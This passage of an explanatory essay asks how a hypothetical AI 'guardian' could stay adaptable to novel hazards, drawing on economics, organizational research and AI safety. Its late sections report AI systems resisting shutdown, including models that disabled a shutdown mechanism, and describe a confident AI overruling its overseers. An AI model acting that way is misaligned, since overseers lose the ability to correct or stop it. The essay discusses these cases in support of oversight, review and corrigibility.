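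Economists have studied similar traps outside disaster prevention. *Some Never Learn* finds that even agents that care about the future can get stuck on an action whose results teach them nothing. *Trapped, Delayed and Handicapped* models rational people who learn about their abilities through education and work, and shows that uninformative options can keep them below their potential. For example, someone who doubts her talent for mathematics might take a job that never tests it, and never find out she could have been an engineer.

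The same reasoning may apply to a guardian, though this is an inference, and prevention could then keep it tied to an old programme. After forty years without a crop blight, the guardian might not know whether its blight programme was still holding the disease back or the disease had died out, so it couldn't tell how many of the programme's chemists it could safely move to the phosphate crystal. It could find out by reducing the programme, but that might cause a blight.

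A guardian can often get the evidence another way. It could test the quarantined grain for fungus in a laboratory, or relax the quarantine on one isolated island. Getting evidence is harder when the guardian intervenes early. If it bans a line of research because the work might lead to a weapon, there is nothing to test.

### Trials that cannot be repeated

The hot stove effect misleads learners after bad results, but they survive to try something else. In a clinical trial, a death among the first patients can help doctors treat later ones. If a guardian causes human extinction or fails to prevent it, nobody is left to learn from the mistake or benefit from the lesson.

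The argument that patience favours exploration is weaker when exploration could end humanity. Suppose a trial has an even chance of finding a method that makes every future year 2 per cent better. If the trial costs a fixed sum, it is worthwhile if the future is long enough. But if the trial could end humanity, a longer future raises the possible loss and the possible gain in the same proportion. The average gain is 1 per cent of the future's value, so the trial is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below about 1 per cent, whether humanity has a hundred years ahead or a million.

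Refusing to experiment can also be fatal. If the crystal will cause a worldwide famine within ten years, the guardian has to compare the danger of an untested additive with the danger of doing nothing. A foresighted guardian could make that comparison, but it would have to estimate both risks without having seen either disaster.

The AI could learn from smaller disasters, as South Korea did from MERS, but not every hazard has a smaller version. A failed harvest in one valley could show what the crystal does to a continent. But if a physics experiment were safe up to some energy and destroyed the planet beyond that, no number of safe runs would teach the AI about the danger.

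### Hazards without a probability

All of these calculations assume that the agent has a list of possibilities and gives each one a probability. Economists use the term unawareness for never having conceived of a possibility. This differs from thinking something unlikely, because evidence can raise a low probability but has no effect on a possibility that isn't on the list.

Suppose the guardian sees harvests fall in wet and dry years alike, always downwind of earlier failures. It knows of two explanations, drought (70 per cent likely) and a fungus (30 per cent). Drought would produce this pattern 1 per cent of the time and the fungus 2 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the guardian multiplies each explanation's probability by how often it would produce the pattern, which gives 0.007 for drought and 0.006 for the fungus. Dividing each by their sum makes drought 54 per cent likely and the fungus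 46 per cent. The guardian has applied the rule correctly, but the real cause is an explanation it hasn't considered.

If it had given the crystal a 1 per cent chance beforehand, and known that a crystal would produce the pattern 90 per cent of the time, the same reports would have raised that chance to 41 per cent. Imagining the possibility beforehand would have helped more than any amount of careful updating afterwards.

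Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that the standard economic models of knowledge, which describe an agent by the set of states it considers possible, cannot represent unawareness in any interesting form. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that an agent that discovers a new possibility should reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. If the guardian learned of the crystal and gave it a probability of 41 per cent, drought would fall to about 32 per cent and the fungus to about 27. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and it applies only after the agent has thought of that possibility.

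An agent can still know that its list is probably incomplete. Karni and Vierø later modelled agents that expect to discover things they cannot yet describe. A guardian could add "something I have not thought of" to its list, although it could not work out how well an undescribed cause would predict the harvest reports. It could also notice that the pattern had only a 1.3 per cent chance under its two known explanations together. Such a poor fit would be a good reason to investigate, so foresight helps here, provided the guardian checks how well its best explanation fits after choosing it.

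### A specialist and a searcher

The guardian could also estimate a single probability for all novel hazards combined and reserve some effort for them. The right amount depends heavily on that probability.

In each period, a known hazard arises with probability 0.10 and a novel one with probability 0.01. One guardian, the specialist, puts all its effort into known hazards. It fails against 1 per cent of them and against 80 per cent of novel ones. The other, the searcher, reserves some effort to look for unfamiliar dangers and new methods. It fails against 2 per cent of known hazards and 30 per cent of novel ones. Any failure is a catastrophe. The risk in each period is

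specialist: 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.009

searcher: 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.005

Over 100 periods, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 60 per cent with the specialist and 39 per cent with the searcher.

Overseers may draw the opposite conclusion from the record. There is a 60 per cent chance that 50 periods will pass without a novel hazard. If so, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 5 per cent under the specialist and 10 per cent under the searcher. Usually neither would have failed, but in 1,000 exercises on known hazards, overseers would see about 10 failures from the specialist and 20 from the searcher. They could reasonably conclude that the searcher was wasting its effort.

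The searcher is safer only if the probability of a novel hazard is above 1 in 500 per period. It adds 0.10 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.001 to the risk from known hazards and cuts the failure rate against novel ones by 0.50, so the two guardians are equally safe when the probability of a novel hazard is 0.001 / 0.50 = 0.002.

| Probability of a novel hazard per period | Catastrophe within 100 periods: specialist | Catastrophe within 100 periods: searcher |
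|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 16% | 21% |
| 0.002 | 23% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 39% |
| 0.03 | 92% | 67% |

A quiet record is weak evidence of which row applies. If the probability of a novel hazard is 0.01 per period, there is a 60 per cent chance of seeing none in fifty periods, compared with 90 per cent if the probability is 0.002. Fifty quiet periods therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.5. The guardian would need about 1,500 quiet periods to rule out a probability above 0.002 with 95 per cent confidence.

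A guardian's conclusion therefore depends mostly on what it believed at the start, even if it has foresight and reasons correctly from the evidence. Suppose one guardian begins by thinking the probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.002. After 50 quiet periods, its average estimate is about 0.005, so it should keep searching. Another begins 90 per cent sure that the probability is 0.0005 and gives 0.01 a 10 per cent chance. Its average estimate was below 0.002 from the beginning, so it should have specialized then, and the same 50 quiet periods make it more confident.

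People who survive under a specialist would also tend to underestimate the danger. Novel hazards arise in 1 period in 100, but the specialist fails against four-fifths of them, and those catastrophes may leave nobody to count them. In the periods that people survive, a novel hazard appears only about once in 500. Survivors who estimated the danger by counting past cases would, on average, get almost exactly the rate at which searching stops being worthwhile. They could correct the estimate if they knew how often the specialist fails against novel hazards, but they would have to see many such hazards to find out.

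Long survival can be a misleading sign of skill even when failures stay visible. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Each firm drew its luck once, when it entered, and in every period new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When extreme luck was rare, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When extreme luck was fairly common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards its starting level of one half. Firms that had lasted 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had lasted 20, because only extraordinary luck could keep a firm going that long. This did not happen when firms drew new luck in every period.

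The argument about selection among firms does not apply to the guardian, because there is only one, but the distinction between lasting and changing luck may. If the guardian happens to serve in a century with hardly any new hazards, its luck lasts, and another decade of success adds little evidence that it could handle a new hazard.

The example also assumes that searching works. If searching reduced failures against novel hazards only from 80 to 70 per cent, the two guardians would be equally safe when the probability of a novel hazard was 0.01, and the one that searched would be less safe at any lower probability. Nobody could measure that improvement directly before a novel hazard arrived.

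## What would keep a guardian adaptable, and what would it cost?

A guardian can't tell from an uneventful record how much effort to spend on unfamiliar dangers, so its makers would have to decide part of that in advance. Organizations have tried several ways to keep themselves searching, and most have a counterpart in AI, though applying any of them to a guardian is an inference.

### Separate units for old and new work

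Management scholars call an organization ambidextrous if it can exploit and explore at the same time. In *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2008) contrast evidence from organizational ecology that most organizations are largely inert with the view that some firms learn and adapt. In their design, a separate unit does the new work with its own processes, structure and culture, but answers to the same senior managers as the old business.

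*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. Firms ran 15 of them in separate units with support from senior management, and more than 90 per cent of those succeeded. Only a quarter of the attempts within existing departments reached their goals. None of the cross-functional teams did, and neither did any of the independent teams outside the management hierarchy, so separation was not enough without senior support. But the sample is small, and firms may have given a separate unit and a senior sponsor to the projects that already looked most promising.

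Larger samples show a weaker effect. *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* (Kerry and DeSimone, 2019) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.23 between ambidexterity and performance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.33. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 firms in the more ambidextrous half would also be in the better-performing half, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (Junni and colleagues, 2013) found a correlation of only 0.06, which would reduce the 57 to 52. It also found stronger effects in studies that measured performance by people's perceptions, so some of the correlation may come from managers who rate their firm highly on everything. Rich firms can also afford to do both kinds of work, which would produce a correlation even if ambidexterity didn't improve performance.

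The evidence on long-term results is mixed. Mathias, McKenny and Crook (2018), in *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, pooled 52 studies and found that ambidexterity helped older firms more but was less strongly linked with long-term performance. Kerry and DeSimone found that exploration and exploitation jointly explained 12 per cent of the variation in performance over periods longer than a year and 2.5 per cent over shorter ones, but this comparison rests on about a dozen samples. None of these studies measured how firms coped with a type of danger they had never faced.

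A guardian could have a separate search programme with its own models, laboratories and standards of success, so that work on the phosphate crystal would not have to compete with work on crop blight for every chemist. Some level above both programmes would still have to decide when to move resources between them. That level could repeat the mistake of Polaroid's managers and judge new work by the standards of the old.

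The main drawback is duplication. At its peak, the telecoms company Ericsson employed 30,000 people in about 100 research centres that often did the same work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* argues that the telecoms crash hit the company harder than most because it had put adaptability ahead of coordination. Separation also doesn't suit every kind of work. *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity*, which draws on 114 studies, found that it helped firms balance the two activities, especially in high technology, but that service firms benefited from avoiding it. A guardian both develops technology and provides a daily service, so separation could help or hinder it.

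### A faster-changing world may call for less exploration

Posen and Levinthal (2012) argue in *Chasing a Moving Target* that a faster-changing world is often not a reason to explore more, because new knowledge goes out of date too. Suppose a guardian uses 10 units of resources to find a better method, which then yields 1 extra unit per period until the world changes. If the world changes every 50 periods on average, the search produces a net gain of 40 units. If it changes every 5 periods, the search produces a net loss of 5.

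Posen and Levinthal simulated organizations that chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown success rates. An organization picked option i with probability

exp(10qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(10qⱼ/τ)

Here qᵢ is its current estimate of the option's success rate, and τ sets how much it explores. If it estimates the success rates of three options at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, it picks the second almost every time when τ is near zero, 79 per cent of the time when τ is 0.5, and 58 per cent when τ is 1. Each period also had some chance of a shock, which gave every option a 50 per cent chance of drawing a new success rate.

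Without shocks, the best value of τ over 500 periods was 0.56. As shocks became more common, it rose at first, while they were still very rare, and then fell. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (2015) similarly reports that frequent changes of direction undermine the value of exploration. March's case for turnover in a changing world rested on a single rate of change, 2 per cent per period.

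Shocks also made the simulated organizations switch options more often, even when τ stayed the same. Favourite options got worse and neglected ones sometimes turned out to have improved, so the estimates drew closer together and there was less reason to prefer any one option. When all ten options improved, an organization noticed this mainly in the option it was already using, so it preferred that option more strongly and switched less often. Similarly, general progress in science could make a guardian's blight methods work better every year and convince it that those methods were especially good.

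The simulated organizations exaggerated some of these results because they averaged over all their evidence, including evidence from before the last shock. Suppose a method has worked 90 times in 100, and a shock then cuts its true success rate to 30 per cent. Its average success rate would take about 200 more uses to fall to 50 per cent. If the organization counted only the last 30 uses, the average would fall that far after about 20.

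*Pack Light on the Move* (LiCalzi and Marchiori, 2014) gave the organizations a way to forget. Once an option had at least 30 results, the program compared the older half with the newer half. The more they differed, the more likely it was to delete the older half. In the better of two versions, it also reset the estimates for options that the organization had not tried since the last deletion. Over 5,000 periods with frequent shocks, the original organizations did little better than chance, while those that could forget still did clearly better than chance. The best amount of exploration still fell as shocks became more common, so Posen and Levinthal's main point held.

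For a guardian, the case for exploring less in a turbulent world is strongest against intelligent opponents and weak against natural processes. What the guardian learns about smugglers may be useless within a year because smugglers respond, but what it learns about dissolving the phosphate crystal stays true because the chemistry doesn't change. The model also contains nothing like a novel hazard, because the organizations know from the start that there are ten options and can try any of them.

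Forgetting poses a particular danger for a protector. If a kind of disaster happens once a century, a guardian that discards everything older than thirty years will usually have no record of one. A guardian would need to quickly discard its estimates of how well its methods work, but keep its records of rare disasters permanently.

### A protected budget and invented hazards

British officials moved staff from pandemic planning to more urgent work, and any organization that ranks tasks by urgency will tend to do the same. A protected budget prevents this. For example, a treaty could reserve 5 per cent of a guardian's computing power and laboratories for hazards not on any existing list, and require the overseers' consent before the blight programme could borrow them.

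One drawback is that the reserve would be unavailable during a severe blight. Another is that protecting money for exploration may not lead to exploration. If the search programme had to report results every year, its agents would learn to pick topics that produce them, and after a decade it might be studying unusual blights instead of new kinds of hazard. Its overseers would have to judge it by something other than the hazards it found, such as how well it handled invented ones.

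Practice on invented problems can prepare an AI system for some real surprises. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a neural network that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation to control the hand. Whenever the network did well, the training software widened the range of simulated conditions, such as cube size and finger friction. The real hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or nudged the cube with a toy giraffe, neither of which had appeared in the simulation. However, the hand solved the hardest scrambles only about a fifth of the time.

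The training software could vary only the quantities that engineers had put into the simulator. A guardian's exercises would have the same limit. They could include a self-spreading mineral only if someone, or the guardian itself, had already thought of one.

This limit can make exercises misleading. In the earlier comparison of two guardians, the searcher failed against 30 per cent of novel hazards and the specialist against 80 per cent. Suppose the searcher got its advantage from exercises, and the simulator can represent only 40 per cent of the novel hazards that might really occur. Against the other 60 per cent, the searcher does no better than the specialist. Its true failure rate is then

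0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.60

Overseers would see the guardian fail 30 per cent of exercises and might believe it was twice as safe as it was. Searching would still be worthwhile if the probability of a novel hazard were high enough, but the threshold would be 1 in 200 per period rather than 1 in 500.

People could cover more hazards by asking outsiders to write some of the exercises and by keeping those exercises secret from the guardian until the day they are run. Biologists, miners and insurers would imagine different hazards. People could also base exercises on real anomalies that nobody has explained, since the world is not limited to what people can imagine.

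Real experiments are not bound by the limits of a simulator, but a guardian powerful enough to protect the world could also do great damage with one. Suppose it runs 50 field experiments a year on unfamiliar materials and organisms, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a catastrophe. Over forty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent. Lowering the chance per experiment to 1 in a million would reduce this to about 0.2 per cent. A search budget would therefore have to limit total risk as well as money.

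Such a limit is hard to enforce because the guardian has to estimate the risk of something it doesn't yet understand. Its estimates are most reliable for experiments that closely resemble earlier ones, but it learns the least from those. A guardian could expand its tests in stages, from a sealed laboratory to one field and then one island, and stop if anything unexpected happened. This works for an additive that stays in place but is much less useful for anything that reproduces, and a fast hazard might not leave enough time for every stage.

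### Different models, so that some can be right

In March's model, slow learners and new recruits kept an organization adaptable because their beliefs still differed from its own. A guardian could get the same benefit by using several models with different training, updating some slowly while its makers regularly replaced others. If one model rated both drought and fungus as unlikely causes of the failed harvests, the guardian could set aside laboratory time to check, even if the other models gave different answers.

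This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each miss 20 per cent of novel hazards. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss a given hazard about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose that all five miss the same 15 per cent of novel hazards because they learned from the same textbooks. The chance that all five miss a hazard is then just over 15 per cent, nearly 500 times higher, even though each model still misses only 20 per cent.

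Current language models seem closer to the second case. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. If that continues, diversity will be hardest to get among the models people would most want to use for a guardian.

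The makers might have to deliberately train models differently, for example one mainly on raw measurements and another without any of the guardian's own reports. These models would probably be less accurate on known hazards.

Acting on dissent also produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless reports, one model raises 200 false alarms in 10,000 such reports. If a flag from any of five independent models starts an investigation, there are about 960. The guardian could manage that many if each investigation took an hour in a laboratory, but not if each required closing a port.

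### Modular design

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll's theory of cascades also suggests reducing the connections among units. If the harm of a reorganization grows with the number of connections, an organization with fewer of them can change with less harm. In the earlier example of a new rule from head office, the reorganization would take 6 unit-months instead of 18 if each department could absorb the change without altering what it asked of its teams.

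A modular guardian might have separate parts for detecting hazards, forecasting their effects and choosing a response, with fixed rules about what each part passes to the next. Its makers could add a soil chemistry module without retraining the one that handles quarantine. Overseers could concentrate their tests on the new module, so larger changes would take less work to verify and overseers would have less reason to prefer small ones.

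A single large neural network offers no such protection, since training on a new skill can damage old ones, though the amount of damage depends partly on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, 2025) compared models taught new tasks by reinforcement learning with models taught by imitating worked examples. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement kept more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more when training had moved their behaviour on the new task further from what it was before. This is encouraging if a guardian needs a modest extension of its skills, but responding to the crystal might require it to behave very differently.

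Modules can also hide a hazard that falls between them. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) describes the equivalent among companies that made equipment for printing circuits on silicon. Established firms organized their engineers around the components of a machine. They handled better components well but repeatedly lost the market when a rival changed how the components worked together. Engineers at Kasper, a leading firm, examined Canon's new machine and called it a copy of their own because they recognized all the parts.

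A modular guardian could miss the crystal in the same way. The crop module would detect poor yields, the weather module unusual dust, and the water module a change in river chemistry, but each reading would fall within the range that the module had learned to ignore. The guardian would need some part that processed the raw data from all three, and each connection between this part and the modules would bring back some of the intricacy that the design was meant to remove.

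### Capabilities that fit many hazards

A guardian doesn't have to foresee a hazard if it already has a defense that works against it. Vaccine researchers have tried to plan this way. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases, as a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. Researchers can't make a vaccine for an unknown pathogen, but they can develop production methods that work for many vaccines. They can also study one or two members of each virus family, so that they know roughly what a vaccine should target when a relative appears.

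Covid-19 tested this approach early. Researchers working on MERS had already learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. The biotechnology company Moderna had a method that needed only a new genetic sequence to make a new vaccine. Scientists in China published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks later. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year.

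The preparation helped because the new virus belonged to a family that people had studied. A vaccine factory wouldn't help against a mineral. To be useful against hazards with no common cause, a capability has to act on their effects. Stored food, for example, helps in a famine whether the cause is crystals, volcanic ash or war. Similarly, a guardian that investigated any unexplained fall in total harvests or rise in total deaths would eventually notice the crystal, even if it had no category for it.

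Such capabilities act late, because harvests fall only after a hazard has started doing harm, and they are expensive to maintain. The world uses nearly 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year. At $250 a tonne, an extra three months' supply would cost about $180 billion, not counting storage. In any one year, the guardian would save more lives by spending that money on a known disease. Levinthal and March argue that narrow knowledge is easier to justify than broad knowledge, and spending on a known disease is likewise easier to justify than a food reserve.

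General-purpose tools can also be dangerous in themselves. A laboratory that can make a vaccine against any virus within weeks has much of what it needs to make the virus.

### Reviewers, replacements and more than one guardian

The measures so far leave the guardian in charge of its own adaptation. Outside reviewers could ask why it had classified nine regional crop failures as drought, and order a soil survey if the answer didn't convince them. They would need their own instruments, because if every harvest figure came from the guardian, they would reach the same conclusion. Keeping the reviewers independent would cost money every year, and giving more people access to the guardian's methods would give an opponent more ways to learn them.

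Scheduled replacement works like staff turnover. The makers could, for instance, train a new guardian from scratch every ten years. Dohare and colleagues' results give this some support, since their experienced network ended up learning less well than a fresh one. But a new guardian will resemble the old one if it learns from the old one's reports and has to pass the same tests. So the makers would also have to change the data or the tests, and they would then know less about how the new guardian would behave.

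A replacement would also lose whatever the old guardian had learned but not written down. The makers could run both for a few years, with the old guardian still in charge, and hand over one region at a time. They would have to set the date for replacement in advance, because if they replaced a guardian only when it performed badly, they would never replace one that had met no novel hazards.

Several guardians could serve at once, but separate teams may build systems with the same faults. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers, working independently from the same specification, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program was very reliable, but in one million tests the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. This happened because some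 parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

The rule for combining several guardians' judgements matters as much as their number. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of recognizing a novel hazard. The chance that at least one recognizes it is 78 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is only 35 per cent, which is lower than the chance for a single guardian. A majority vote makes a group less likely to recognize a hazard than one member alone when each member is more likely to be wrong than right, which may be normal with novel hazards.

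Any one guardian should be able to make the others investigate, but none should be able to take irreversible action alone. If three guardians each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to spread a chemical over the world's farmland, and any one of them may act, the chance of a mistake is about 3 per cent. If two have to agree, it falls to about 0.03 per cent.

Several guardians would lack some of the advantages of a single one. They could disagree about a hazard until it was too late to act, compete for resources, or come under the control of rival governments. They might also copy one another's successful methods, as firms do, and after a few decades people would be paying for several guardians that all had the same ideas.

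### A guardian that accepts correction

Review and replacement work only if the guardian allows them. In *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Omohundro and Bostrom gave the same reasons for an agent to protect its goal.

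Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted the AI to

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not try to get anyone to press it;
4. make sure that any systems it builds, and its own later versions, behave in the same way.

One proposal is to make the AI indifferent to being shut down. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 by its own measure if it carries on and 10 if it shuts down. It would give up as much as 90 to keep people away from the shutdown button. If its designers add a bonus of 90 for being shut down, both outcomes are worth 100 and it has no reason to interfere. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If it built a new system to monitor soil, it would lose nothing by leaving the button out. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all four of their requirements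 and left the problem open.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another route in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their AI is unsure what people want and treats an attempt to stop it as evidence. Suppose a guardian thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that spreading an additive would be worth +10 to people and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −10. If it acts on its own, it expects 2. If it lets people decide, and they judge wrongly 5 per cent of the time, it expects

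0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5

so it prefers to defer. Now suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the additive is good. It expects 9.8 from acting alone and only 9.4 from deferring, so it would rather overrule them.

Forty years of good decisions would give a guardian grounds for confidence in its own judgement, and a guardian with this design stops listening when it is confident. People would lose little by this if the confidence were justified. But the guardian would have earned it only on known hazards, so its past success could do harm when a new one appears.

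Current AI systems do not reliably accept being stopped. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it, and in some conditions this happened in up to 97 per cent of runs. The models may have done this without any wish to survive, simply because training had rewarded them for finishing tasks. A guardian that had learned to finish its blight programme no matter what would be just as hard to redirect.

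People who can correct a guardian can also make it worse. A government that could order it to stop relying on quarantine could also order it to classify opposition parties as a hazard. In the earlier example of the brain implant, people needed to correct the guardian's definition of devastation. A company that sold the implants would have an equally strong interest in changing that definition in the opposite direction.

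Dividing the authority among several people reduces the risk of capture but makes repairs harder. Suppose ten people hold keys and each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. Suppose also that each honest keyholder has about a 60 per cent chance of recognizing a real fault.

| Keys needed to change the guardian | Chance that enough holders recognize a real fault | Chance that enough holders are corrupt |
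|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 7 of 10 | 38% | 1 in 12 million |

For simplicity, the middle column treats all ten as honest. The right-hand column is much too optimistic, because it assumes that people become corrupt independently. A coup or a bribe from one rich company could corrupt several of them at once.

The makers could require few keys for mild interventions and many for drastic ones. Three key holders might be able to order a public investigation, five to block a particular action, and nine to rewrite the guardian's goals. Even blocking an action is risky, because opponents could choose that moment to attack. Making the goals hard to hijack in this way would also leave them almost as rigid as if nobody could change them.

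### What a guardian could do without help

A guardian with foresight could start many of these measures itself, but it could also end them. After thirty years without a novel hazard, a guardian that had set up its own search programme would have honest reasons to shrink it. Measures that help only when something unprecedented happens are the most vulnerable to such cuts.

| Measure | Could the guardian adopt it alone? | What people have to build in or maintain |
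|---|---|---|
| Separate search programme | Yes | A rule against closing it in quiet years |
| Letting old evidence expire | Yes | Permanent records of rare disasters |
| Protected budget | Only until it changes its mind | Control of the budget |
| Simulated hazards | Partly | Exercises that the guardian did not write |
| Diverse models | Partly | Separate data and separate developers |
| Modular design | Partly, if it can redesign itself | The original division into parts, and tests of the whole |
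| General-purpose capabilities | Yes, within its mandate | Money for stocks that may never be used |
| Outside review | No | Independent instruments and staff |
| Scheduled replacement | No | The date, and the ability to train a successor |
| Several guardians | No | Separate makers and rules for joint action |
| Corrigibility | It could cooperate, but people could not rely on that alone | Training before deployment, and keys in several hands |

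People would have to maintain their own skills for as long as the guardian served. After forty years, perhaps few of them would have worked on a pandemic or a famine without its help, and a reviewer who had never done the job could hardly tell whether the guardian was doing it badly. People could stay in practice by running one region's defences themselves for a month each year. The region would be less safe during that month, and after many quiet years its inhabitants would have good reason to question the risk.
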